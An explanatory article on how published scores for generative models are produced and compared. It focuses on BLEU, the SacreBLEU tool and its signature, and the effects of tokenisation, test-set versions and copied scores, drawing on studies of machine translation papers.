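# Standard scoring tools and the reproducibility of metrics for generative models: SacreBLEU in machine translation and its counterparts in other tasks

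## How a published score is produced, and when two scores can be compared

A generative model is a program that produces new items, such as translations, summaries, images, pieces of music or candidate molecules. Researchers mostly compare these models with automatic metrics. A metric turns a system's outputs into a score, a number meant to reflect their quality, usually by comparing them with human-made or real data, called a reference. Metrics are quick and nearly free to run, unlike human judges, so papers rely on them heavily. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* that, of 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a text generator, 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human judges.

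Papers usually compare their new results with copied scores, which are numbers taken from earlier papers without recomputing them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Its large Transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation in BLEU, a metric that checks how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. The best earlier system in its well-known results table, a group of convolutional networks named ConvS2S that translate jointly, scored 26.36. Vaswani and colleagues computed the 28.4 themselves and copied the 26.36 from an earlier paper.

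Copying published scores is common, and it saves researchers from rebuilding or rerunning other people's systems. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers and found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with copied scores, a practice that was rare before 2015. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 release reports for language models with downloadable weights and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while 8 reran the other models under one setup. Language models did the coding for that count and no human has checked it, so the exact figures could change. Türkoğlu grants that copying is sometimes the only option, because nobody outside the company that owns the other model can run it.

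Whether 28.4 against 26.36 means anything depends on how each number came about.

### From model weights to a number in a table

A published score starts with the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers save these at intervals as checkpoints, then choose which checkpoints to use for the score. Vaswani and colleagues averaged the last 20 for their large model and the last 5 for the base one. Training data also affect the score, including through details that papers seldom mention. Marie and colleagues trained English–German systems that differed only in the maximum length of the training sentences. The system scored 30.9 BLEU with a limit of 120 word pieces and 26.6 with a limit of 60. That difference presumably lies in the translations themselves, so no scoring tool would remove it, and it becomes a problem when researchers attribute it to a new method.

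Next the model generates outputs for a fixed list of test inputs. Vaswani and colleagues used beam search, which in their case kept four candidate translations going at once, with an adjustment for length and a cap on how long a translation could run. Language models today often pick words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so a run with a different seed (the number that starts the random process) produces different text. Two test sets with the same name can also contain different inputs. The English–German test set in the Transformer table comes from the 2014 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004. Post (2018) writes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that many researchers do not know this and do not say which version they used.

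The next step is preprocessing, the changes that people or programs make to outputs and references before scoring. For text, the main change is tokenisation, which splits the text into the units that a metric counts; for images, it might be resizing. Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese–English translations, from one WMT 2020 system, with several kinds of preprocessing. The translations got 25.5 BLEU as submitted, and 27.8 after aggressive tokenisation and some tidying of the punctuation in both the outputs and the references.

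Software that implements the metric then computes the score under some settings. One BLEU setting is whether "The" and "the" count as the same word. Post tried to recover the settings used in several influential papers and often failed. For the Transformer paper, it remained unclear whether the scoring had ignored case.

The last step is to combine the results for many test items into one score. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, while many other metrics score each item and take the mean. Either way, a few items can strongly affect the score. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Japanese–English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU dropped from 25.5 to 18.7, although a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of outputs. Researchers can also average over several training runs with different seeds, or at least report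 the spread, but they hardly ever do so for language models at the current scale. Türkoğlu found more than one run, or a spread, in 4 of the 40 reports and in none of the 26 from 2024 or later. This is understandable, because a second run doubles the cost of training, but it means readers can't tell how much of a lead is due to chance.

Post's measurements give a rough idea of how much scoring choices alone can change a result. One English–German system scored between 25.8 and 26.6 on the 2017 test set under three common ways of preparing the text, and up to 27.2 when case was ignored. The widest gap is 1.4 points, so the Transformer, with its two-point lead, probably did beat the older system, unless the two versions of the test set added a good deal to the difference. A half-point lead, which is closer to what an ordinary paper reports, could come from scoring alone.

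### Reproducible, comparable, valid

People tend to confuse reproducibility, comparability and validity when they criticize a score. A score is reproducible if others can obtain it again from the released materials. Two scores are comparable if they come from the same test data, implementation and settings, so that a difference between them reflects the systems. Validity is a property of the metric rather than of any one score, and a metric is valid if higher scores go with better output.

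The 25.5 and 27.8 above can both be reproduced, since WMT publishes the translations, but they are not comparable. A company that scores two private models with the same script gets comparable scores that no outsider can reproduce.

Validity can fail even when two scores are computed the same way and their difference is statistically significant. In the same Japanese–English contest, the system NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and its rival Tohoku-AIP-NTT 25.5. Marie and colleagues computed both scores with SacreBLEU, a tool that fixes how BLEU is computed and prints its settings, and the difference passed a significance test, but human judges ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. Better reporting doesn't solve this problem, and Post's paper is explicitly limited to how researchers report BLEU, not how well it stands in for human judgement. Schmidtová and colleagues report that BLEU and ROUGE, a similar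 metric popular for summaries, correlated poorly with human ratings in several studies, and that automatic metrics of this kind miss factual errors such as a wrong name or number.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checks published benchmark results for AI models separately for reproducibility and comparability, and finds widespread problems with both. For 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacks at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, most often the temperature or the limit on output length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a result, so there is nothing to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. The uniform 5% threshold ignores sampling variance, so chance may explain some of those differences.

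In *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (2018), Cohen, Xia and colleagues proposed distinguishing three things that a later study might reproduce. A value is a number that somebody measured or calculated; a finding is a relation between values, such as one system scoring higher than another; and a conclusion is a broader statement drawn from the findings. In the Transformer table, 28.4 is a value, its lead over 26.36 is a finding, and the superiority of the new design is a conclusion. They use "replicability" for a separate question, whether anyone can repeat the experiment at all. Two of Cohen and colleagues' own papers had reported average frequencies of negation in the same collection of texts that differed by roughly a factor of two.

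Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) discuss this distinction in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, and their results show why it matters. They reran several metrics that compare texts through embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents them. The paper introducing one such metric, BaryScore, had reported an average correlation with human ratings of 0.721 for BaryScore and 0.657 for a competitor, MoverScore. Chen and colleagues got nearly the same value for BaryScore, 0.720, but they also got 0.720 for MoverScore, so they did not reproduce the finding that BaryScore was better.

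SentSim, another metric in the study, shows that a result can be exactly reproducible and still support a wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues reproduced its reported correlations exactly. Because the code had been released, they could see that it read the wrong column of the data file and had been comparing SentSim with the translation model's confidence in its own output instead of with human ratings. With the right column, SentSim fell below the baselines it had seemed to beat.

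### What a reader can do when something is missing

Few papers release everything. Schmidtová and colleagues found no details of the metric's implementation in 57.3% of the papers from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and in 66.2% of those from INLG, a smaller one on text generation. Among the ACL papers, 17.9% promised code that was not there when the surveyors checked. The consequences for a reader depend on which item is missing. Each row of the table assumes that everything else is available.

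| Missing item | What a reader can still do | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Metric code | Score all systems' outputs afresh with another implementation | Confirming the published number, except by luck |
| Settings | Try likely settings until one returns the published number, or rescore every system under one chosen set | Certainty about what the authors did, if nothing matches |
| References | Use a metric that needs no reference, or ask human judges | Recomputing the published score |
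| System outputs | Run the model again and score the new outputs | Checking the outputs that the authors scored |
| Model weights | Rescore the released outputs with any suitable metric | Trying the system on new inputs |
| Outputs and weights together | Copy the published score, or train a new model from the description | Any new measurement of the original system |

When code and settings are missing, a failed reproduction can be hard to explain. MoverScore's developers did not release their evaluation scripts for image captions, so Chen and colleagues had to guess the preprocessing. They got a correlation 12.8% lower than the reported one and could not tell whether the error was theirs.

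System outputs are probably the most useful thing to release for their size. Metrics use outputs and references, and sometimes inputs, but not the model's weights. Anyone who has the translations can therefore score them with a metric developed after the system ran, and can score every system being compared with the same software. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend releasing outputs for this reason. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) ranks publishing all raw results, including the generated music, as the first step up from publishing a paper alone, ahead of access to the system or its code. The release has to be complete. Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual metric for generated images, compares a large set of them with a large set of real ones, so a few selected samples are not enough to compute it.

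Having the outputs also makes a significance test possible. The usual test in translation resamples the test sentences at random, with repetition, perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often one system still scores better. This requires both systems' translations of each sentence, which a copied score doesn't include, so, as Marie and colleagues point out, the test cannot be run on a comparison with a copied score.

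Item-by-item records also help explain why two scores differ, which the averages alone would not show. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, reran three language models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and compared their answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs had drawn different test examples using the same procedure. On another, the official record for one model contained empty answers, which scored zero, where the rerun produced actual answers, though mostly poor ones.

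Two recent releases differ in whether outsiders can recompute their results. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), a study of a method for scoring content for AI answer engines, includes a record of the outcome of every query, and readers can recompute every number in it offline. Offline recomputation matters because the commercial models behind such engines may change, and the same queries could return different answers a month later. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, includes summary tables but no raw generations, checkpoints or scores for single items. According to its notes, outsiders cannot recompute the results from what was released.

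When a system's outputs and weights are both unavailable, later authors can only copy its published score. If the score comes with a full record of its settings, they can score a new system in the same way and compare the two. Without that record, no correction factor can make the scores comparable, because the same change of settings can raise one score and lower another. In Post's measurements of one online translation system, switching from a common tokeniser to WMT's own raised the English–German score from 25.8 to 26.6 but lowered the English–Czech score from 20.7 to 20.1. Researchers can still train a new model from the published description, but this gives a score for the new model, not the original.

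## BLEU before 2018 and the design of SacreBLEU

Machine translation researchers ran into the problem of unrecorded settings early because nearly all of them reported the same metric, BLEU, for many years. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *Bleu* (2002) as an automatic substitute for human evaluation, and it was still the field's dominant metric when Post wrote about it in 2018. The formula is short, and most of the trouble comes from how the text is processed before scoring.

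### Computing BLEU

BLEU is based on the assumption that a good machine translation shares many words and phrases with a professional one. For each n from one to four, it computes the precision pₙ, which is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that also occur in the reference. Single tokens mostly test word choice, and longer runs also test word order.

BLEU clips n-gram counts to keep a system from inflating its precision by repeating words from the reference. Each n-gram is credited at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice and a system outputs only "the" five times, the clipped precision is 2 out of 5, whereas the plain precision would be 100%. When there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

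BLEU then combines the four precisions as a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the fourth root. One very low precision greatly lowers the score, and a precision of zero makes it zero.

Precision alone would favour short outputs, since a system could keep the few words it was sure of and drop the rest. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c tokens and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 (no change) when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter. The full definition is

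BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The output "The editor saves rich-text documents." has one wrong word when scored against the reference "The editor saves rich-text files." The full stop is a separate token, and the tokeniser can either keep "rich-text" whole or split it into "rich" and "text". The matches are as follows.

| | "rich-text" as one token | "rich" and "text" as two tokens |
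|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| 2-grams | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 3-grams | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 4-grams | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Product of the four precisions | 0.083 | 0.171 |
| BLEU | 53.7 | 64.3 |

The output and reference have equal length, so the brevity penalty is 1 in both columns. In both, the wrong word causes one single token and two n-grams at each longer length to fail to match. But splitting the compound adds one more matching n-gram at every length, which raises the score by more than ten points with no change to the translation. If the tokeniser kept the hyphen as a third token, the score would be 70.7.

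Against the same reference, an output that stops after "The editor saves rich-text" has four tokens to the reference's six, and all its n-grams are correct. It would score 100 without the brevity penalty, which is exp(1 − 6/4), or 0.607, and reduces the score to 60.7. That is still higher than the first-column score for the complete sentence with one wrong word, which is a reason not to read much into BLEU for a single sentence.

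BLEU was designed for whole test sets. The software adds up the n-gram matches and totals over all sentences, computes the four precisions once from the sums, and compares the total lengths. Long sentences therefore count for more than short ones, which is how a single sentence of 10,000 repeated tokens could pull down a whole system's score in the experiment by Marie and colleagues. Pooling also avoids the zeros that can occur when sentences are scored separately. If the output had been "The editor stores rich-text files.", with the error in the middle, no 4-gram would match and the sentence would score 0 on its own, although five of its six tokens are right.

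People who score single sentences use smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small value. For the "stores" sentence, SacreBLEU's three smoothing methods give 25.4, 38.0 and 48.5 at their default values. Over thousands of sentences, the choice of method almost never matters, because some 4-gram will match.

The documentation on PyPI's *sacreBLEU* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages) gives an example of a realistic score. An English–German system on the 2017 WMT test set has 1-gram to 4-gram precisions of 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%. Its output is longer than the reference (62,880 tokens against 61,287), so there is no brevity penalty, and its BLEU score is 20.8.

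*BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) tested several variants of BLEU against human judgements and found that a simplified version agreed with them better than the standard one. A metric that everyone computes in the same way is still useful for comparing papers, even if a better formula exists, but by 2018 researchers were computing BLEU in different ways.

### The settings that papers left out

Post describes BLEU as a family of methods with parameters, and lists four: the number of references, how to compute the length penalty when there are several references, the maximum n-gram length, and the smoothing. Most of them rarely cause trouble, because there is usually one reference, the maximum n-gram length is practically always four, and smoothing hardly affects the score on a whole test set.

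The number of references affects BLEU scores. The 2017 WMT test set for English–Finnish has two references, and Online-B, an online translation system that Post used throughout, scored 22.04 with one and 25.25 with both. Clipping would lead one to expect this increase, since a second reference gives every n-gram another chance to match. Some well-known Arabic–English and Chinese–English test sets from NIST, the US standards institute, came with four references, and systems scored in the high 40s and later the low 50s on them. Post points out that readers who see these scores next to ordinary WMT scores in the 20s conclude that some languages are much easier to translate, when part of the gap comes from the number of references.

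Preprocessing caused more trouble in practice. Both "tokenised" and "detokenised" BLEU, as researchers often called them, tokenise the output and the reference before counting. With user-supplied preprocessing, researchers prepare the reference with their own tools and give the result to the scoring script, whereas with metric-internal preprocessing the script receives plain text and tokenises it. Two scores are comparable only if the reference was processed in the same way, and user-supplied preprocessing leaves that processing to each research group.

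To measure the effect, Post took online-B's translations for twelve language directions in the 2017 WMT contest, six out of English and six into it, and scored them after four treatments of output and reference:

- the ordinary tokeniser from Moses, a widely used translation toolkit;
- the same tokeniser with compounds split at the hyphen, as in the worked example;
- the same tokeniser, with every word that occurs fewer than two times in the training data replaced by a placeholder;
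- the tokenisation inside WMT's official scoring script.

The table below lists six of the twelve directions. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, excluding the placeholder treatment, which Post describes as a hypothetical mistake.

| Direction | Moses tokeniser | Compounds split | Rare words replaced | WMT's own | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 1.8 |
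| English–Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| English–Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| Latvian–English | 21.1 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| English–Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| Czech–English | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |

The gap averages about 1.0 over all twelve directions and reaches 1.8 for German–English. Ignoring case widens it. German–English scores 31.2 with the Moses tokeniser and case-sensitive scoring, and 34.2 with WMT's tokeniser and case-insensitive scoring, so two papers could report scores three points apart for identical translations. Post remarks that the effect of case was well known, yet many papers didn't say whether their scores were case-sensitive.

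The placeholder column is hypothetical but plausible. Before models learned to build rare words out of pieces, many systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced every other word with a placeholder. If a script did the same to the reference, a rare word in the output would match a different rare word in the reference. The score for Finnish, where a noun can take many forms, rises by more than three points. An early version of Post's own research workflow also preprocessed the reference, a milder mistake that shifted scores by half a point.

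Readers could correct for all this if papers described their preprocessing. Post tried to recover the configuration of seven well-cited papers and managed it for three. Chiang's 2005 paper had used metric-internal tokenisation and ignored case, a 2015 paper by Jean and colleagues had used its own preprocessing, and the paper on ConvS2S, the convolutional system in the Transformer table, had reported scores of both kinds. The other four remained unclear. They include the Transformer paper itself, Google's 2016 paper on its neural translation system, and the 2014 paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio that introduced attention, the mechanism on which the Transformer is based. Luong and colleagues, whose 2015 system split compounds, mention the splitting on the project's website but not in the paper.

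The 2014 English–German test set has two versions, which added to the confusion. The WMT organisers found problems in the data during the contest and removed about a tenth of it. Afterwards they corrected the faulty part and released the full set. English–German was the only language pair affected that year, and most papers on new neural architectures went on to report results on it.

### How parsing had solved the same problem

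Post modeled a solution on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser marks nested phrases, such as the noun phrase "The editor" in "The editor saves files". The PARSEVAL metric, from 1991, represents each phrase as a label with a start and an end, and compares the parser's phrases with a human annotator's. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's phrases that the parser found. The reported score, F1, combines the two.

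PARSEVAL, like BLEU, leaves some details of the calculation open, such as whether to count the phrase that covers the whole sentence, which every parser gets right. Researchers in parsing settled these details by all using one program, evalb, with one parameter file. The file excludes the top phrase, empty elements and punctuation from the score, and treats the labels for adverb phrases and particles as equivalent. Other choices could reasonably be defended, but this hardly matters because everyone uses the same ones. Post credits evalb with nearly thirty years of comparable scores on the *Wall Street Journal* portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences.

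Parsing researchers had less opportunity than translation researchers to change the reference by accident, because the treebank supplies the tokens together with the trees. But evalb did not make every comparison safe. Post cites work by Rehbein and van Genabith from 2007, who found that F1 scores were unreliable for judging which languages are harder to parse, since the reference data for different languages follow different conventions. BLEU has the same limitation. A score of 33 into English and one of 20 into Turkish are little evidence of which translations are better, even if both are computed carefully.

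### Why the existing scripts were not enough

Translation researchers already had several BLEU scripts, which did mostly the same arithmetic but differed in how they handled input text. The Moses toolkit's *multi-bleu.perl* was popular and simple to run, but it expected the user to have already tokenised the system output and the reference. MultEval was a toolkit for significance testing, and its developers explicitly recommended that users supply their own tokenisation.

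The script that WMT used for its official results, *mteval-v13a.pl*, did its own tokenisation, which in principle solved the problem. But it required the output and the reference to be wrapped in XML, which was inconvenient enough that people used something else. Rico Sennrich and the other developers of Nematus, a translation toolkit, removed the XML requirement in a script called *multi-bleu-detok.perl*. Post thought this was a good idea but didn't go far enough, because users still had to find the reference file and pass it to the script themselves, and could alter it before doing so. SacreBLEU's PyPI page credits Sennrich with the original idea and Post with the first version of the code.

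### What SacreBLEU does and why

Post released SacreBLEU in October 2017, a year before the paper appeared. Its design has four main parts, each of which removes one reason two groups might get different BLEU scores for the same translations.

SacreBLEU takes plain text and tokenises it itself. Users supply translations with punctuation attached to words and capitals in place. Any translation system can produce such text, whatever units it uses internally, so all systems can be scored in the same way. SacreBLEU then applies one tokeniser to both the output and the reference. If the input looks already tokenised, it prints a warning unless the user turns the warning off.

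This choice slows training when developers reward a model for a higher BLEU score on every sentence it produces, because each sentence must be turned back into text for scoring. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) instead computes BLEU directly on the model's token numbers on the graphics processor. It scored 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 19 milliseconds, while NLTK, a standard language-processing library, took 764 milliseconds on the main processor. TensorBLEU's scores depend on the model's tokeniser, so they can track one model's progress but can't be compared with another model's. Filipek still recommends SacreBLEU for published results.

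**It downloads the references.** The user names a test set and a language pair, and the program fetches the source sentences and later scores the translations against a reference that the user never has to open. Post calls this a "protective layer", and it would have prevented Post's own half-point error. The names also distinguish versions of a test set. The 2014 English–German set with 2,737 sentences is `wmt14`, and the one with 3,004 is `wmt14/full`. According to the release notes on PyPI's page for *SacreBLEU* 2.1.0, the developers added checksums in January 2019, which let the program detect a download that differs from the expected file. An earlier release had made the program stop with an error when the output and the reference have different numbers of lines, because sentences would otherwise be paired with the wrong references.

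SacreBLEU reproduces WMT's official scores. Post chose WMT's tokenisation for backwards compatibility, without arguing that it was the best available. The contest had used it for years, so researchers can compare SacreBLEU's scores with those in WMT's own tables. The developers tested the first release against every score from the 2017 contest, in all language directions. SacreBLEU differs from the old script in one detail. When set to ignore case, it lowercases every letter, whereas the old script lowercased only A to Z and would have left Cyrillic capitals, for example, unchanged.

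**It prints its settings** as a signature, a short string that authors can paste into a paper. Post's 2018 example starts with the word BLEU, followed by the seven fields below in order, separated by plus signs. Each field is an abbreviated name, a dot and a value.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `c.mixed` | Case counts, so "The" and "the" are different tokens |
| `l.en-de` | English to German |
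| `#.1` | One reference |
| `s.exp` | Exponential smoothing, which acts only if no n-gram of some length matches |
| `t.wmt14` | The official 2014 WMT test set, with 2,737 sentences |
| `tok.13a` | The tokenisation of WMT's *mteval-v13a.pl* |
| `v.1.2.10` | SacreBLEU version 1.2.10 |

Readers can use this string to install the same version and score a new system in the same way. They can also see that two published scores are not comparable when one signature has `c.mixed` and the other has `c.lc`, for lowercase.

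The signature format changed with version 2.0.0 in 2021, because the plus signs clashed with the name of another metric, chrF++. Vertical bars now separate the fields and colons separate names from values, so `c.mixed` has become `case:mixed`. A new field, `eff`, records whether the program lowers the maximum n-gram length for very short sentences; "no" means that it always uses n-grams up to length four. The test set and language pair no longer appear, even in the documentation's examples where the user names them on the command line. Authors therefore have to state them separately, and the signature alone no longer distinguishes the two 2014 test sets.

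The version number matters because the program's behaviour has changed over time. Since February 2019 it has used a Chinese tokeniser by default when the user specifies Chinese as the target language. Version 1.5.0 changed the default value for one kind of smoothing. Version 2.2.1 fixed a bug that made the program use each reference twice, according to the changelog on Safety CLI's *Sacrebleu* page. That bug should not have affected BLEU scores, because clipping limits each n-gram's count to its highest count in any one reference, and a duplicate doesn't raise that limit. A tokeniser bug could change scores, but if a paper reports the version, readers can find out whether its scores were affected.

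Users can still get around most of these protections. They can supply their own reference file, which is necessary for test sets that SacreBLEU doesn't include, and they can switch off the tokeniser, an option that the developers "grudgingly enabled" in April 2018, according to the release notes. If users switch it off and score text they have tokenised themselves, the score again depends on their own preprocessing, but the signature will contain `tok:none`, which shows readers that the tokeniser was off.

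### What later versions added

The latest version, 2.6.0, came out on 12 January 2026, according to the release list on piwheels' *sacrebleu* page. Since 2018, the tool has grown well beyond BLEU, mainly by adding metrics, tokenisers and statistical tests.

SacreBLEU added chrF in January 2018 and TER in September 2020. ChrF compares runs of up to six characters, so it needs almost no tokenisation, and it gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending. TER, the translation error rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. Each metric has its own signature, and differences in their defaults are easy to miss. By default, BLEU distinguishes capitals and TER ignores them, because each follows the convention of an older program. ChrF is also easily confused with its variant chrF++, which adds single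 words and pairs of words to the comparison. In the PyPI documentation, the same German translations score 52.0 with chrF and 49.0 with chrF++.

SacreBLEU needed extra tokenisers because its default, the WMT tokeniser, relies on spaces between words. Japanese has none, so the default treats long stretches of text as single tokens, hardly any of which match the reference. In the documentation's example, one set of Japanese translations scores 2.1 with the default and 14.5 with a tokeniser that finds word boundaries. SacreBLEU selects the right tokeniser if the user names the language pair, but it does not detect the language from the text, so a user who supplies only a reference file would get 2.1 for these translations. There are now dedicated tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, one that splits text into single characters, and two that split text into word pieces and cover far more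 languages. The last two were built from the multilingual test sets Flores-101 and Flores-200.

Version 2.0.0 added two significance tests. The first is the resampling test that translation researchers commonly use, with 1,000 resamples by default. The second, approximate randomisation, randomly swaps two systems' translations sentence by sentence and checks how often the shuffled pair shows a score difference at least as large as the real one. It does this 10,000 times by default. The program fixes the random seed and records it in the signature, so a rerun gives the same p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance.

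The documentation applies both tests to systems from the 2017 English–German contest. LIUM-NMT scores 26.6 BLEU and online-B scores 26.7. (Post's table has 26.6 for online-B with the same tokeniser; the tenth of a point may be rounding.) The p-value is 0.31 with the resampling test and 0.81 with approximate randomisation, so by either test the BLEU difference could easily be chance. But online-B also leads on chrF, by 56.3 to 55.9, and that difference is significant by both tests, at 0.024 and 0.039. The developers note that significance doesn't show which system is better. They are similarly cautious about the confidence interval the program can print for a single system, and suggest comparing systems directly.

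Later additions to SacreBLEU make it easier to compare new systems with older ones. The program can download test sets up to WMT 2024, which Safety CLI lists under version 2.5.0, and the translations that systems submitted to the 2021 and 2022 contests. A researcher can, for instance, score NiuTrans's 2021 Chinese–English entry with the same version and settings as a new system and run a significance test on the pair, instead of copying a published score. SacreBLEU can also restrict a score to sentences originally written in a given language. This is useful because test sets often mix original text with translated text, which tends to be simpler and more literal and can be easier for a system to translate back.

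## Machine translation research after SacreBLEU

SacreBLEU let researchers compute BLEU the same way, but it could help only if they used it and published its settings. Marie and colleagues checked what researchers did in practice by annotating 769 papers by hand. The papers were published from 2010 to 2020 at ACL and five related conferences, and each compared at least two translation systems.

For each paper, they recorded the metrics used and whether there was a human evaluation, a significance test, a comparison with copied scores or any use of SacreBLEU. Where scores had been copied, they also checked whether the compared systems had used the same data. Their criterion for SacreBLEU was lenient, since they counted a paper as using it if at least one system had been scored with it, even if the signature was missing. They counted scores as copied only when there was evidence of it.

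### What papers reported between 2010 and 2020

BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it without a second metric or human judges. The share relying on BLEU alone rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Earlier in the decade, authors more often added TER or METEOR (which gives credit for synonyms). Significance testing peaked in 2011, when 65.0% of papers included a test, and fell sharply after 2016.

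In 84 of the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020 (38.5%), the authors claimed that a method was better although the compared systems had used different training, tuning or test data. Marie and colleagues checked for this only in papers with copied scores, nearly 40% of the total for those years, so almost every paper that copied scores had the problem.

They counted any difference in preparation, including a different vocabulary of word pieces. Some of these differences may have hardly mattered, but others probably did. In their own training runs, adjusting the capital letters in the training data lowered an English–German score from 31.5 to 30.9, and leaving out one collection of training texts lowered a Japanese–English score from 20.4 to 19.6. Papers often report improvements of about this size for a new method.

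In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4%, all relied on BLEU alone, compared at least some copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems with different data. Marie and colleagues also gave every paper a mark out of four, with one point each for a better metric than BLEU or a human evaluation, a significance test, scores computed in a comparable way, and identical data. The average mark fell over the decade.

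They say that SacreBLEU gradually gained users after 2018 but was still far from widely adopted in 2020. A later count suggests that about half of papers then used it. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, examined 345 translation papers from the 2020 to 2023 editions of ACL and EMNLP, another leading conference. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, again 98.8%. Of these, 183 mentioned SacreBLEU and 36 mentioned Moses, whose BLEU script leaves tokenisation to the user. In the other 122, Cavalin and colleagues could not tell how the score had been computed. A mention of SacreBLEU doesn't show that every system in the paper was scored with it.

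### Six scores for the same translations

Marie and colleagues applied common kinds of preprocessing to the outputs of two systems from the 2020 WMT contest and to the references, then scored them with SacreBLEU. The underlying translations were the same throughout.

| Preprocessing | Japanese–English (Tohoku-AIP-NTT) | Chinese–English (Volctrans) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters lowercased | 26.9 | 38.2 |
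| Punctuation normalised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation normalised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| Tokenised aggressively, punctuation normalised | 27.8 | 39.5 |

Preprocessing raises the Chinese–English BLEU score by up to 2.9 points. The top five entries in that contest, all scored the same way, ranged from 35.9 to 36.9. A researcher could therefore tokenise the Volctrans translations aggressively and report a score 2.6 points above the leader's, although Volctrans tied for third on BLEU. Human judges ranked Volctrans first, but a score raised by preprocessing would not be evidence that its translations were better.

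The effects also differ between the two systems. Normalising punctuation leaves the Japanese–English score unchanged but adds 1.2 points to the Chinese–English one, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. ChrF, which compares runs of characters, varies much less. Apart from lowercasing, no treatment moves it by more than 0.6 on its 0 to 100 scale.

### Misuses of SacreBLEU

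Marie and colleagues found papers that compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools. Post's measurements of online-B show how such comparisons can mislead. Suppose an older paper used the Moses tokeniser to compute its German–English score, and a new system produced exactly the same translations. Scored with SacreBLEU, the new system would seem 1.8 points better. For English–Russian it would seem 1.3 points worse, because WMT's tokenisation gives the lower score there.

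In October 2017, the month of SacreBLEU's release, the developers of Moses added a warning to their BLEU script that its scores depend on the user's tokeniser and that other groups are unlikely to be able to reproduce them. Marie and colleagues found that, despite the warning, researchers often kept using the script and comparing its scores across papers.

Authors who did use SacreBLEU often left out the signature. Readers can guess that they kept the default settings, but not which version of the program or the test set they used.

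Two SacreBLEU scores with identical signatures are not always comparable, although Marie and colleagues write that they are. The signature records what SacreBLEU does to the text, but not what users did to it beforehand. Their own table suggests the problem, since all six rows could carry the same signature in the current format if the tokeniser stays on. SacreBLEU warns about tokenised input, but only the person running the program sees the warning.

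Even careful authors can produce SacreBLEU scores that aren't directly comparable. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Meoli and Wdowiak (2026) rebuilt Wdowiak's earlier Sicilian translation system and compared small models trained from scratch with adapted versions of NLLB-200, a multilingual model that covers Sicilian. They used SacreBLEU with WMT's tokenisation throughout, but scored the small models on text that the models' own tokeniser had already processed, as Wdowiak had done for the original system, and the NLLB models on raw text. They note that the two groups of scores in their main table are "not strictly comparable".

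The main conclusion holds, because the best small model scores 10.9 from Sicilian into English and NLLB-200 scores 29.0 even before adaptation. The choice between raw and tokenised text matters more in the other direction, where one adapted model scores 21.72 on raw text and 25.69 on tokenised text. The tokenised score is higher because the tokeniser removes accents and expands contractions, so a misplaced accent no longer prevents a match.

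Wdowiak's original baseline had a published score of 25.1 into Sicilian. A reader comparing it with the new model's 21.72 would conclude that translation had got worse over four years. Meoli and Wdowiak could check, because they had the old test set of 121 lines and had rewritten the old tokeniser. On the lines absent from its training data, the new model scores 45.07 under the old conditions, about 20 points above the baseline. Most of the discrepancy came from the change of test set, since on raw text the same model scores 39.43 on the old lines and 21.72 on the new ones. Few later authors could make this check, but Wdowiak had built the original system.

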